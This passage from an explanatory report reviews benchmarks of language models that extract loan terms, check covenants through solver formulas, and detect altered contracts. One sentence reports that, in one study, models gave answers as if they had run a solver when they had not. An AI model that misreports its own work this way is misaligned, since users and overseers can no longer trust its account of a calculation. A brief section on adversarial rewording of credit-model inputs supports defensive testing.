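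Even with guidance, the best score on the threshold was 92%. ISDA also found that smaller models often extracted the basic threshold but not the wording that changes it when a party's credit rating changes. If a $10 million threshold falls to zero after a downgrade, such a model would still report that the contract allows $10 million of unsecured credit.

With examples, CDMizer scored slightly higher on thresholds than three of the eight larger models. For each annex, it drew its examples from the other 59, so it never saw the answer it had to produce. But only 37 annexes had a relevant threshold clause, so a single annex changes a score by almost three percentage points, and small differences in rank mean little. Mridul and Seneviratne also graded their own system by hand.

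Errors in the answer key can also distort test scores. An example in ISDA's appendix quotes a clause that rounds both deliveries and returns of collateral down to a multiple of $10,000, but the coded version beside it rounds deliveries up. If the test's key contained similar errors, a model that copied the clause correctly would have lost marks. A lender that builds its own test should have a second person check the key.

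### Ten credit agreements and two scores of zero

ISDA gave its models clean text, while Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, sent PDFs to six models through each supplier's interface. Their test includes ten public credit agreements of 97 to 218 pages, with 13 fields for each, or 130 checks.

| Model | Checks passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 113 | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 111 | 85.4% |
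| Gemini 3 Pro | 110 | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 105 | 80.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 0% |

The two Claude models never read the agreements because Anthropic's interface, which limited PDFs to 100 pages, rejected all ten files. Every field therefore counted as a failure. (The researchers attribute all ten rejections to the limit, although they list one agreement at 97 pages.) The zeros don't measure how well either model reads a contract, but zero is a fair score for the system, because a bank that had built its system the same way would have received no answers. Splitting the files or converting them to text first might well have raised the score without changing the model.

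A buyer should ask for two figures. The first is the share of all requested fields that the system gets right, counting every field as wrong when the output is invalid. The second is the share it gets right when the output is valid. Across the five document types tested, Ferguson and colleagues report 4.6% on the first measure and 72.9% on the second. Most of the gap comes from company financial reports with 369 fields, for which no model produced valid output. Some returned nothing, and others broke off early or added stray commas that made the output unreadable to strict software. Asking for a dozen loan terms at a time is much safer than asking for everything at once.

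Suppliers also offer a mode that forces a model's output into the required structure, but it did not reliably help. With it, GPT-5's score on the credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 84.6% to 88.5%. A lender would need to test the mode with its own model and fields.

GPT-5 failed 17 checks across ten agreements, which is far too many for a limit database that nobody reviews. The scoring may also be too lenient for this use. By default it accepts any amount within 0.1% of the correct one, which allows an error of $60,000 on a $60 million commitment.

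By July 2026 a commercial system could handle very long outputs. Reducto (2026), which sells document extraction software, reported 99.6% precision and recall with no failed files on LongExtractBench. This test, by the company micro1, uses documents with hundreds of pages and thousands of fields. The announcement gives no separate score for loan agreements.

### Small models, large models and money fields

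*A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compares Olava Extract, a small specialized model, with five large general ones. The researchers work for Onit, which makes Olava Extract. They tested the models on 24 public contracts in which lawyers had labelled 508 answers across 26 fields. Each model received the whole contract and had to return every answer with a supporting passage.

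Olava Extract had an F1 of 0.842, and the best large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 0.820. With only 24 contracts, that gap is weak evidence that Olava Extract is more accurate. Olava Extract cost about 2 cents a contract when run in batches, while the others cost 15 to 46 cents. GPT-5.4 found the most terms, with a recall of 0.902, but its precision was 0.686, so almost a third of what it extracted was wrong by the lawyers' labels.

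Money fields were the weakest group. No model scored above 0.700 on total contract value or above 0.476 on annual contract value. This may be partly because the testers did not convert amounts to a common notation, so a correct figure in a different format could count as an error. Neither field is a loan commitment, but the result suggests that a vendor's average score may not apply to the field a lender cares about most.

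The central bank study shows how such errors affect a decision. Its system accepts a security as collateral only if the prospectus passes six criteria. Two open models from 2024 reached precision of 0.90 and 0.91 and recall of 0.80 and 0.82. The study calls the system cautious because it rejects more eligible securities than it accepts ineligible ones. But only 82 of the 285 labelled documents were ineligible, and the better model wrongly accepted at least one in ten of those (about 9 to 16, depending on which reported scores are used in the calculation).

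The researchers scored the extracted values separately from the decisions, because a system can reach the right decision using the wrong value. For example, it could correctly refuse the example drawing but base the refusal on the old $50 million limit. Similarly, only fixed principal amounts are eligible, so a system that extracts the wrong amount still reaches the right decision if that amount is fixed too.

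In one of the more recent tests, by Hübers and colleagues, a human expert compared 41 answers from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini with reference answers, and all 41 matched. With so few answers, the true error rate could still be about 7%. None of these tests includes a model released in autumn 2026. Newer models probably score higher on single, clean contracts, but that would not show how well they handle amendments, which is the larger gap in the evidence. Lincoln and colleagues leave amendments and schedules to future work, and the example loan's limit depends on both.

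### Checking the quotation

A source quotation needs two checks. The first is whether the passage exists in the file, which code can confirm. After the model answers, LEXI searches the converted document for each quotation and highlights the ones it finds on the page. If an answer has no highlight, the reviewer knows that the model may have invented its evidence.

The search can ignore differences in spacing and line breaks, but it should require numbers to match exactly. The central bank researchers found that a common measure of text similarity rates $10,000 and $100,000 as almost the same, because they differ by a single character.

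The second check is whether the passage supports the answer. A sentence that gives one lender's commitment as $25 million may be quoted accurately but is not evidence for the total. A person can judge this, or a second model can do so first and pass doubtful cases to a person. Testers sometimes skip this check. In the LEXI test, for example, the expert compared only the answers, so the 41 matches don't measure the quality of its quotations.

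Applied to the example loan, the usual checks give these results for the answer of $50 million:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the quotation appear in the file? | Passes |
| Does it give the total revolving commitment, in dollars? | Passes |
| Do the lenders' shares add up to the answer? | Fails if the file has the current schedule, which adds up to $60 million; probably passes if it has only the old one |
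| Was this wording in force on 15 July 2026? | Fails if the register lists the amendment |
| Does the administrative agent's record show the same commitment? | Fails |

Both quotation checks pass because the original agreement set a limit of $50 million. Only a check that uses the amendment or information from outside the file reveals the mistake.

Shah and colleagues tested whether a second model could use a register to tell if a quoted document is still in force. They used 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. The checking models received an answer that cited the old standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. With a correct register, they caught nearly every outdated citation, but a simple lookup would have caught them all.

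The researchers then deleted half the entries, so the register wrongly showed 24 replaced standards as current. Gemini 3.1 Pro had caught 23 of those 24 from the texts alone, but it caught only 1 with the faulty register. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. When warned that the register might be incomplete, these three models caught most of the standards that the faulty register had made them miss, but they also again raised false alarms about standards that a newer document had updated without replacing.

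Loan amendments are harder than this test because they usually change a few clauses and leave the rest of the agreement in force. Even so, the result supports keeping the two checks separate. Code can look up the quoted document in the register, while a model compares the documents without access to the register. If their results differ, a person reviews the case.

Neither check can find an amendment that is missing from both the folder and the register. In the standards test, the models always received the newer document. For the example loan, the lender would have to ask the administrative agent for a list of all amendments and the current commitments, and compare that list with the file before relying on the extracted limit.

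## Checking a borrower's figures against the contract

Once the lender has confirmed the $60 million commitment, it can test the borrower's request. The test takes a few lines of arithmetic for the example loan, but small differences in a definition or a date can change the answer.

### The example in full

A new drawing has to keep total drawings within the commitment and total debt within 3.0 times EBITDA. With *D* for total debt and *E* for EBITDA, three figures describe the covenant:

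- The debt ratio is *D* / *E*.
- The debt capacity, which is how much more the borrower could owe, is 3.0*E* − *D*.
- The earnings cushion, which is the share by which EBITDA could fall before a breach, is 1 − *D* / 3.0*E*.

| | Before the request | After an $8 million drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings | $48 million | $56 million |
| Room left in the commitment | $12 million | $4 million |
| Total debt | $57 million | $65 million |
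| Debt ratio | 2.85 | 3.25 |
| Debt capacity | $3 million | −$5 million |
| Earnings cushion | 5% | −8.3% |

The request fits within the commitment, but granting it in full would break the covenant. The lender should release at most $3 million. A 5% cushion is small compared with the 25% to 35% of projected EBITDA that Sidley's *Financial Covenants in Private Credit Transactions* (2026) gives as typical when a loan is made.

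The refusal depends on the words "including after each new drawing" in the covenant. Lenders typically test a continuing debt covenant once a quarter, according to Sidley. Without those words, the $8 million drawing might be allowed on 15 July and cause a breach only at the end of September. Other clauses can have a similar effect. LexisNexis notes that a borrower usually has to show that no default exists on the date of the drawing and after it. A credit agreement that FTI Consulting disclosed lets the company add loan facilities without a cap if, among other conditions, its debt ratio afterwards is at most 4.00.

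The debt and EBITDA in the ratio can also have different dates. LSTA's *Financial Definitions 101* (2024), slides from the American loan market's trade association, gives a sample definition that uses debt on the day of the test but EBITDA from the latest period with accounts, typically four quarters. Compliance certificates arrive 45 to 60 days after a quarter ends, so on 15 July the $20 million of EBITDA probably covers the year to 31 March. A program that also took the debt from the March certificate would miss anything borrowed after 31 March.

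LSTA's sample definition also subtracts the borrower's cash from its debt. Unless the agreement excluded the new cash, an $8 million drawing would then raise debt and cash equally, and the ratio would not change until the borrower spent the money. If the agreement instead let the borrower add $2 million of expected cost savings to EBITDA, the ratio after the drawing would be 2.95 and the request would pass.

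The amendment's date also matters. Suppose the borrower asks for $3 million, which would take drawings to $51 million and the debt ratio to exactly 3.0. Assume its figures are the same on both dates below.

| Date of request | Commitment in force | Correct answer | Result if the system uses the wrong commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2026 | $50 million | Refuse | Releases a drawing that exceeds the limit by $1 million |
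| 15 July 2026 | $60 million | Allow | Refuses a drawing the lender promised to fund |

A reader could pick the wrong date from Law Insider's *THIRD AMENDMENT TO CREDIT AGREEMENT*. The amendment took effect on its closing date, but its changes to the loan terms applied only from a separate "Third Amendment Effective Date".

### Direct reading and formulas

A lender can give a model the clause and the borrower's figures and ask for the answer, which is direct reading. Alternatively, the model can translate the clause once into a formula that ordinary software applies to every new set of figures. The formula for the example loan has two parts:

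- drawings + request ≤ $50 million before 1 July 2026, and ≤ $60 million from that date
- debt + request ≤ 3.0 × EBITDA

A spreadsheet could apply this formula if the figures were complete. A formula solver is a program that can also work out whether any numbers could satisfy all the conditions in a list at once.

If the certificate leaves out EBITDA, the solver returns "undetermined", because some values of EBITDA would satisfy the covenant and others would break it. A spreadsheet that treated the blank as zero would report a breach. If the borrower had asked for $13 million, drawings would reach $61 million, and the solver could rule out the request without an EBITDA figure.

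A solver can also compare two formulas by searching for a combination of figures and dates on which they give different results. If it proves that none exists, the formulas are equivalent, which sample calculations could not establish, however many were run.

### Training a small model to write the formulas

In November 2026 Hall and Eiers published a test of both designs. Loan data is often confidential, so their system, FormaFin, trains small open models that a bank can run on its own computers. The main model has 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Before FormaFin's training, answers computed from the model's formulas were right 53.2% of the time.

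A larger model first translated 1,000 covenant clauses into formulas to serve as training examples for the small model. Automatic checks removed formulas that the solver could not read, that used undeclared inputs, or that a separate model flagged as inconsistent with the clause. Training on the remaining 789 examples raised the small model's accuracy to 85.8%.

The small model then practises on 828 other clauses that have no reference answers. This works because a covenant states its limit, which determines how a correct formula must behave near it. For a maximum debt ratio of 3.0, the solver tries the formula at 2.94, 3.00 and 3.06. If the formula is correct, the borrower can comply at 2.94 and 3.00 and is in breach at 3.06. The solver repeats the tests for each date and condition that changes the limit.

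The test exactly at the limit catches a formula that uses "less than" where the clause uses "no more than". In the example loan, that mistake would wrongly block the $3 million drawing on 15 July.

A formula earns a reward of 0 if it is unusable and 0.3 + 0.7*s* otherwise, where *s* is the share of tests it passes. Training makes the model more likely to write high-scoring formulas, and it raised accuracy from 85.8% to 94.8%. When another language model judged the formulas instead, accuracy reached only 91.4%, probably because a judge can overlook a slightly wrong threshold that a calculation at the limit would reveal. A formula could still pass every test while using the wrong financial items, for example by comparing the wrong kind of debt with 3.0 times EBITDA.

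For that reason, the last stage compares the formulas produced by two separately trained models. If the solver proves them equivalent, the system uses the formula without review. Otherwise, an analyst receives the clause and an example where the two formulas give different results.

### Results on CovenantBench

Hall and Eiers tested the models on CovenantBench, which contains 143 covenants from 108 loan agreements that American companies had filed publicly. No borrower in the test appears in the training data. The researchers made 1,064 compliance certificates. In most, earnings or debt put the borrower 1% or 5% past a limit or 1%, 5% or 20% inside it. Others had missing figures. The researchers used the certificates to ask 2,527 questions about whether the borrower complied, how large its earnings cushion was and how much more debt it could take on.

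| Model and method | All questions | Compliance | Earnings cushion | Debt capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, direct | 64.8% | 86.6% | 34.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, direct | 79.1% | 91.6% | 67.9% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, direct | 85.8% | 92.4% | 75.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, direct | 88.8% | 89.5% | 87.5% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, trained to write formulas | 94.8% | 95.7% | 95.0% | 93.5% |

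The poor results on breaches came mainly from the two weakest direct readers. The 70B model answered 94.6% of questions correctly when earnings could fall by 20% before breaching a limit, but 52.2% when the borrower was 1% to 5% past a limit. It usually detected the breach but calculated the shortfall correctly in only 27.5% of those cases. A lender needs that figure to decide whether to waive a breach or demand repayment. The 27B model had no significant drop on breaches, so the weakness does not affect all direct readers.

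The formulas can also check another model's answers by flagging any that differ from the calculated result. Across seven models, they caught 95.6% to 99.7% of the wrong answers.

The benchmark is easier than a lender's work in several ways. Each certificate gives EBITDA as a single amount, so nobody has to decide which cost savings count toward it. The agreements date from 1993 to 2015. The answer key comes from two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B. Hall and Eiers kept only clauses that both models read the same way, which favours simple clauses. Formulas scored 88.8% on the 27 clauses whose limits depend on dates or conditions and 96.3% on the rest.

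The scores also miss some errors involving dates. Over three training runs, 397 formulas answered every benchmark certificate correctly, but the solver proved that 50 of them (12.6%) were wrong for other possible certificates. Of those 50, 47 applied a covenant before its effective date, and no benchmark certificate covered those dates. For the example loan, a test set containing only July requests would miss a formula that wrongly applies the $60 million limit in June.

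Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, found a similar effect in law. Bae wrote rules to decide which Korean companies counted as small or medium-sized, and compared the results with 10,901 annual statements by the companies themselves. Adding one transitional provision, which let some companies keep their old status until March 2018, raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%. A tester who left that provision out of both the rule and the answer key would have seen no error. A lender can guard against this by testing its formulas on past drawings that its staff decided without using those formulas.

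### What formulas add for a strong model

Claude Sonnet 5.5, reading the clauses directly, answered 97.0% of the CovenantBench questions correctly. That figure counts every question equally, while the 94.8% for the small model's formulas is an average over clauses, so the gap between them is weak evidence about which method is more accurate. Still, the 97.0% result weakens the argument that a lender needs formulas for accuracy. Formulas mostly helped models that were poor at the arithmetic.

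Sonnet's score may also be too high, because half the answer key came from its own readings of the clauses. For the same reason, many of its remaining errors probably came from misapplying clauses it could interpret correctly, and a formula would prevent those errors.

A bank with 100 covenants that asks three questions about each one every quarter needs 1,200 answers a year. At 97.0% accuracy, 36 of them would be wrong, and staff would not know which. If each covenant is translated into a formula instead, staff can review the 100 formulas once and reuse them until the agreements change. But a mistake in a formula recurs every quarter, so the first review has to be careful.

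Using formulas only to check Sonnet's answers would create a fair amount of work, because about two-thirds of the answers they flagged would be correct. At the published rates, the formulas would flag about 73 of Sonnet's 76 wrong answers on the benchmark and about 140 correct ones. Using only formulas that two translators agreed on cuts the false positive rate from about 5% to at most 0.8%, but leaves 11% of the questions without an automatic check.

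Formulas also give the same result every time. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, ran a 7B model repeatedly with a little randomness in its output. Its answers to questions about retrieved documents were identical in 56% of cases, while its database queries, which have a strict structure like formulas, never varied. Formulas can also reduce the cost of model calls. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), a model writes rules for assessing company founders as code, and applying them to 100,000 people takes no more model calls than applying them to 1,000.

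Unannounced model updates can change a direct reader's results as well. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Between March and April 2026, GPT-5.4's score on an invented construction insurance policy rose from 96.6% to 100% with the same prompt and model name. A later update could lower the score.

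Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which sells a system that runs such rules through a solver. The written rules also served as the answer key, so the system's perfect scores show that the solver follows them. On 20 especially difficult cases, one GPT-5.4 configuration matched the system, while three other model configurations failed the same case.

Translating less numerical clauses into formulas can make a model's answers less accurate. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, asked five models whether statements followed from the wording of confidentiality agreements. Four of the five were more accurate when they answered directly than when they translated the text into formulas for a solver. With the solver, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell from 68.4% to 45.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 63.1% to 74.5%. The translations often left out assumptions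 that the contract took for granted, even though the researchers had relabelled the test to suit strict logic. A debt ratio suits a formula much better than a condition such as "no material adverse change", which has no number to test.

Wang and colleagues also found models giving answers as if they had run the solver when they had not. The lender's own software should therefore run the solver and store its output, so nobody has to trust a model's account of the calculation.

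### When two translators agree

Comparing two translations of a covenant can reveal likely errors without an answer key. In the FormaFin test, two versions of the 7B model produced equivalent formulas for 132 of 143 covenants. On those, 98.4% of answers were correct, compared with 38.4% on the other 11. Disagreement was therefore a strong sign that a person should check the clause.

Agreement between the two versions is weaker evidence. The solver proved that 19 of the 132 formulas they agreed on differed from the answer key on some certificates, and 16 of those were wrong only for dates on or before the day a limit took effect. Both versions had learned from the same examples and made the same mistake. Models from different families agreed on fewer covenants (78% to 79%), but where they agreed, they answered at least 99.9% of the questions correctly. A lender with few loans would probably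 prefer this stricter pairing, since its analysts can read the remaining fifth of the clauses themselves.

Models from different companies can also share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. So replacing two weak translators with two strong ones may reduce errors but make the remaining ones harder to find by comparing their outputs.

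*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) uses a similar check. A model turns a legal rule into a formula, puts the formula back into English and translates that English into a second formula. If a solver finds that the two formulas differ, some meaning has probably changed along the way. This check needs only one model, but it would miss a misreading that appears in both formulas.

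In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) compared nine models' translations of ten provisions of EU law. A solver listed the situations in which two translations gave different outcomes, and a model described selected ones as concrete cases for a lawyer. Some disagreements matched real disputes among legal commentators. For the example loan, such a case might read: "The borrower asks for $3 million on 30 June. One formula allows it and the other does not." A credit officer could use the amendment to decide which outcome is right, without reading either formula.

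### Letters of credit and incomplete checks

A decision can be correct even if a necessary check was never made. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *From Letter-of-Credit Requirements to Executable Specifications*, studied this problem using 345 real cases from one institution. Under a letter of credit, a bank must pay if documents such as the invoice and the bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for the goods) comply with the stated terms. A bank that refuses must list its objections in a single notice and cannot later rely on any it left out, so it needs to find every discrepancy.

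In their system, a 9B model translates each requirement into small tests, such as "the invoice shows a country of origin", and ordinary software applies them. The researchers trained the model on 2,000 artificial examples because the real records are confidential. They compared the system with an agent that looked up fields and judged them itself, and with tests written by human annotators. All the systems used document values that people had already checked, so the results don't reflect errors in extracting those values.

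| System | Requirements judged correctly | Discrepancies found, of 86 | Cases examined completely, of 345 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, judging by itself | 54.2% | 28 | 0 |
| Untrained 9B model writing tests | 76.6% | 37 | 88 |
| Trained 9B model writing tests | 82.4% | 39 | 162 |
| Human-written tests | 93.5% | 49 | 233 |

Because 97% of the requirements were satisfied, the percentages in the first column are a poor measure of how well a model finds problems. The trained model found fewer than half the discrepancies. It accepted 16 of the 64 faulty cases and rejected 132 of the 281 sound ones. Approving every case would have given more correct decisions, 81% compared with 57%, but would have caught none of the faulty ones. At least 9 of the model's 48 correct rejections were based only on mistaken objections.

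Even the human-written tests missed 37 discrepancies, so a better translator would not eliminate all errors. The software had only six kinds of test, one of which checked whether a field contained the required words and would therefore accept "not insured" when the requirement was "insured". The tests also wrongly marked 145 satisfied requirements as failed, often because a document expressed the right information differently.

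A further 378 of the 4,871 requirements concerned fields the system did not cover, and the researchers left them out of the scores. A lender cannot leave out conditions its system does not cover, so if a loan agreement sets ten conditions for a drawing and the system has formulas for eight, the output should list the other two as unchecked.

### When the system should not calculate

*VerifiQuant* (Ko, Yeh and Lin, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a calculation is justified before doing it. Its library has 250 entries, each covering one type of financial formula. An entry states when the formula applies, which inputs it needs, what values are plausible and which conventions a question might leave open, such as whether "6" means 6% or 600%. A model selects the entry, fills in the inputs and identifies any unresolved conventions. Code checks for missing or implausible inputs and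 does the arithmetic.

The researchers tested VerifiQuant on 80 questions that they had altered so that almost none had a single valid answer. A comparison system, which found the same library entries but wrote and ran its own program, gave a number for 48.8% of the questions. That fell to 27.5% when its prompt described all the checks. VerifiQuant gave a number for 10.4%.

| Fault in the question | Gave a number: checks described in the prompt | Gave a number: VerifiQuant |
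|---|---|---|
| Implausible value | 30% | 8.3% |
| Unresolved convention | 80% | 21.7% |
| Missing input | 0% | 10% |
| Outside the system's scope | 0% | 1.7% |

A good prompt was enough to handle obvious faults. The 10% for missing inputs comes from two questions where the library entry had a valid default, so it was reasonable to answer them. The gains were larger on faults that are easy to overlook. In one question, a changed share price implied a gain of 6,500% in a week, and both comparison systems gave that figure as the answer.

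Much of the improvement came from making the checks one at a time. When Ko and colleagues gave a model the entry's rules as text in separate steps, it answered 8.8% of the faulty questions with a number, about the same as VerifiQuant. Running prepared code mainly helped on sound questions, raising the share answered from 74.8% to 84.0%.

These refusals also reduce the number of correct answers. On 250 sound questions, VerifiQuant answered 81.2% correctly, compared with 96.8% for the system without checks. On 199 questions whose formulas were missing from a smaller library, VerifiQuant declined 88.9% and answered 7.0% correctly, while the system without checks answered 95.0% correctly. VerifiQuant gave wrong numbers on 4.0% of those questions, hardly less than the 4.5% for the system without checks.

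The altered questions also came from VerifiQuant's own rules, which gave it an advantage. In a separate test, five people with financial training decided that 46 of 80 questions should not be answered with a plain number. VerifiQuant gave a plain number for 4 of those 46, and the system with the checks in its prompt did so for 6. That difference is too small to show which system is better.

The low coverage is less of a problem for loans, because the lender knows its covenants in advance and can prepare a formula for each. The checks on inputs are worth copying. Suppose a certificate lists debt as 65,000, in thousands of dollars, and the system reads it as $65,000 but correctly reads EBITDA as $20 million. The ratio comes out at about 0.003, and the drawing passes the check. A rule that stops any ratio far from the previous quarter's 2.85 would catch the mistake before the lender paid out.

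## Finding altered, contradictory or missing terms

A correct covenant calculation protects the lender only if the contract in the file contains the terms the parties agreed on. Suppose someone changes the example loan's new limit from $60 million to $80 million shortly before the lenders sign the amendment. A review system can quote the $80 million accurately and make no arithmetic errors, but still use the wrong limit. A typing mistake can have the same effect, as the Prudential mortgage showed.

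### Changes that should and should not affect the answer

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Deleting one word can reverse a deal, while reformatting all 100 pages of the agreement leaves it unchanged. The table shows the correct answers for 15 July after various changes to the example loan. In the last row, the agreement also has a clause that the lenders are "not obliged to fund a drawing that would breach the covenant".

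| Change | Total commitment | Must the lenders fund the $8 million drawing? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | No, because the debt ratio would reach 3.25 |
| New file format, or rewording with the same meaning | $60 million | No |
| Limit raised to $80 million | $80 million | No |
| Maximum debt ratio raised from 3.0 to 3.5 | $60 million | Yes |
| $2 million of expected savings added to the definition of EBITDA | $60 million | Yes, because the ratio would be 2.95 |
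| "Not" deleted from the funding clause | $60 million | Yes, even though the drawing would breach the covenant |

Raising the limit to $80 million does not change the last column, because the debt covenant already blocks the drawing. A tester who asked only about the drawing could not tell whether the system had read the new limit, so the answer to the test question has to depend on the term that changed.

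Scanning errors are awkward to classify because they can change the text without changing the deal. If conversion software misreads a $60 million limit on a blurred page as $80 million, the correct limit is still $60 million, but the model receives the same text as it would after a deliberate change. No model can tell the two apart from that text alone, so someone has to look at the page image or find another copy.

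### Paired testing

In a paired test, the tester asks the same question about the original contract and an altered copy, then compares the answers. The answer should stay the same after a harmless change and move to the new correct value after one that affects the answer. A system that answers $60 million for the original and $50 million for a copy altered to $80 million fails the test, even though its answer changed.

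The tester therefore needs the right answer for both versions. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, ran a related test on small open models, partly with confidentiality agreements. They left each agreement unchanged and replaced the obligation in the question with an unrelated one. The models changed their verdicts 43% to 50% of the time. These rates don't necessarily mean the models did badly, because "yes" was the right answer to only half of the original questions. If the agreements rarely contained the replacement obligation, a perfect model would also have changed its verdict about half the time. For some of their court cases, the researchers avoided this problem by using only pairs whose correct answers differed.

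A model may also change its answer because it is sensitive to almost any edit. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers to medical questions when they changed the patient's gender, and 14.1% when they paraphrased a sentence instead. The first figure alone could be mistaken for evidence of bias. The researchers recommend comparing each targeted edit with a harmless one of similar length.

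A lender could change the limit in 100 test amendments and reword a similar amount of text in another copy of each. If the system gives the correct new limit in 95 of the first group and changes its answer in 2 of the second, it is probably reading the limit. If it changes its answer in 40 of the second group, it is too unstable to use, however well it does on the first. (How many pairs a lender needs is a question for validation.)

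Rewording can affect credit decisions too. *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring* (Schwab and Kriebel, 2026) studied models that predict whether borrowers on peer-to-peer lending sites will default. Small changes to borrowers' loan descriptions could substantially alter the predictions, even when the meaning stayed the same. Training the models on altered descriptions made them more stable without making their predictions worse.

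That result is only a loose guide to contract extraction, because an amendment states the limit to be extracted, while a loan description can't show whether the borrower will default. It applies more directly to a tool that scores how risky a clause is, because a borrower's lawyer could try several wordings and keep the one with the best score.

### The $80 million limit, altered in one place or two

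The person who changes the limit to $80 million may change only the clause, leaving the schedule of lenders at $25 million, $20 million and $15 million. Those amounts add up to $60 million, so the document contradicts itself. A few lines of code can find the contradiction by adding up the schedule and comparing the total with the limit.

A more careful person also changes the shares to $35 million, $25 million and $20 million. The figures then add up, so a reader with no other information has no reason to object.

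| Check | Only the clause altered | Clause and schedule altered |
|---|---|---|
| Does the quotation appear in the file? | Passes | Passes |
| Do the lenders' shares add up to the limit? | Fails | Passes |
| Does the document contradict itself? | Yes | No |
| Does the limit match the approved terms? | Fails | Fails |

A better model can't fill the gap in the second column, because the evidence is outside the document. The lender has to compare the contract with the terms it approved.

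The altered limit might also go unnoticed for months. With EBITDA at $20 million, the covenant allows only $3 million of new debt, so the borrower can't reach even the agreed limit. If EBITDA later rises to $27 million and the other figures stay the same, the borrower could ask to draw another $20 million. That would bring its debt ratio to 2.85, which the covenant allows, and its total drawings to $68 million, which is within the altered limit but $8 million over the agreed one.

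### Comparing the contract with the approved terms

Ordinary file comparison is the right tool when the lender has text versions of both the approved draft and the version for signature. The software aligns the two texts and marks every insertion and deletion. It would always mark the change from $60 million to $80 million, whether or not the schedule had changed too.

The approved draft should come from the lender's own records. If the borrower's lawyers supply both files, or a ready-made comparison, they may have used a draft that already contained the change. Someone should also check the main figures against the credit committee's approval, in case the error was made before the lender approved the draft. These checks should happen before signing, because a lender that signed a contract with the wrong figure would probably have to prove the mistake.

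Asking a language model to do the comparison instead adds a risk for no benefit. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. The best model had an average F1 of 71.2 out of 100. Three of the models also had to find added lines, and they did far better at that. Scores tended to fall when fewer lines were missing, so models may do even worse when a contract has lost a single sentence.

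Those models are old, and current ones probably do better. But a simple program finds every missing line in such a test, so there is little reason to use a model for that step.

After a file comparison, a model can help by sorting the changes by importance, since the comparison shows a corrected comma as prominently as a new limit. The reviewer should still be able to see the full list. Simple rules can also send every changed number, date, definition or "not" to a person, however the model sorts it.

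File comparison works badly on scans. The software that converts a scan to text may produce hundreds of false differences, such as broken words and misplaced line breaks, and a real change is easy to overlook among them. It could also misread an altered 8 as the original 6 and hide the change. The lender can avoid most of these problems by asking for the text file that the signed copy was printed from. It should then check the amounts and dates against the scan, because the text file may not match what people signed.

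When a restated agreement replaces an old one, the lawyers may renumber sections, move definitions and rewrite whole passages. A text comparison then marks much of the document as changed. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes an alternative that splits a template into its main concepts and has a model decide whether the new contract contains each one. This can match clauses that have been moved or reworded.

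For financial terms, a lender could instead extract the same fields from both agreements and compare the values with code. At 92% accuracy, the best result in ISDA's test on collateral thresholds, at least one of the two values would be wrong in about 15% of comparisons if the errors were independent. Most of these comparisons would raise false alarms, because two mistakes seldom produce the same value. The comparison would also miss any change outside the chosen fields.

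Sometimes there is no approved text, for instance when a fund buys a loan that other lenders negotiated. The fund can still compare the file with the administrative agent's records, but otherwise it has to look for problems within the document.

### Older tests on altered documents

The largest test of this kind is CLAUSE, by Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*. They used a model to alter commercial contracts and confidentiality agreements, producing more than 7,500 altered files. Most files contain several changes. The researchers divided the changes into five types:

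- ambiguous wording
- omissions
- inconsistent use of defined terms
- structural flaws, such as broken cross-references
- direct inconsistencies

Each of the five types has one version that conflicts with another part of the contract and one that conflicts with the law, which makes ten kinds of change.

In the first of three tasks, models had to detect whether a contract contained any discrepancy. On the commercial contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged about 92% of the altered ones, by far the highest recall of the four models tested. Its precision was about 49% and its accuracy about 48%, which imply that it also flagged roughly 95% of the unaltered contracts. A program that flagged every contract would have had perfect recall and about the same precision.

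About half the contracts in the test were altered. If 10 of a bank's 1,000 contracts were altered, the model would flag about 9 of them and about 940 unaltered ones.

The second task was to classify the problem as a contradiction within the contract, a conflict with the law, or neither. The researchers supplied only altered contracts, so "neither" was never correct, and guessing between the other two would have scored about 50%. On the commercial contracts, the models scored 47% to 64%.

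In the third task, the models had to quote each faulty passage and explain what was wrong. A quotation counted as a match if it shared at least one sentence with the altered passage, which favors models that quote at length. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the explanations from 0 to 5, so Gemini also graded its own explanations. The explanations scored around 4 for clarity but only around 2 for completeness, so a reviewer could easily mistake a clear explanation for a complete one.

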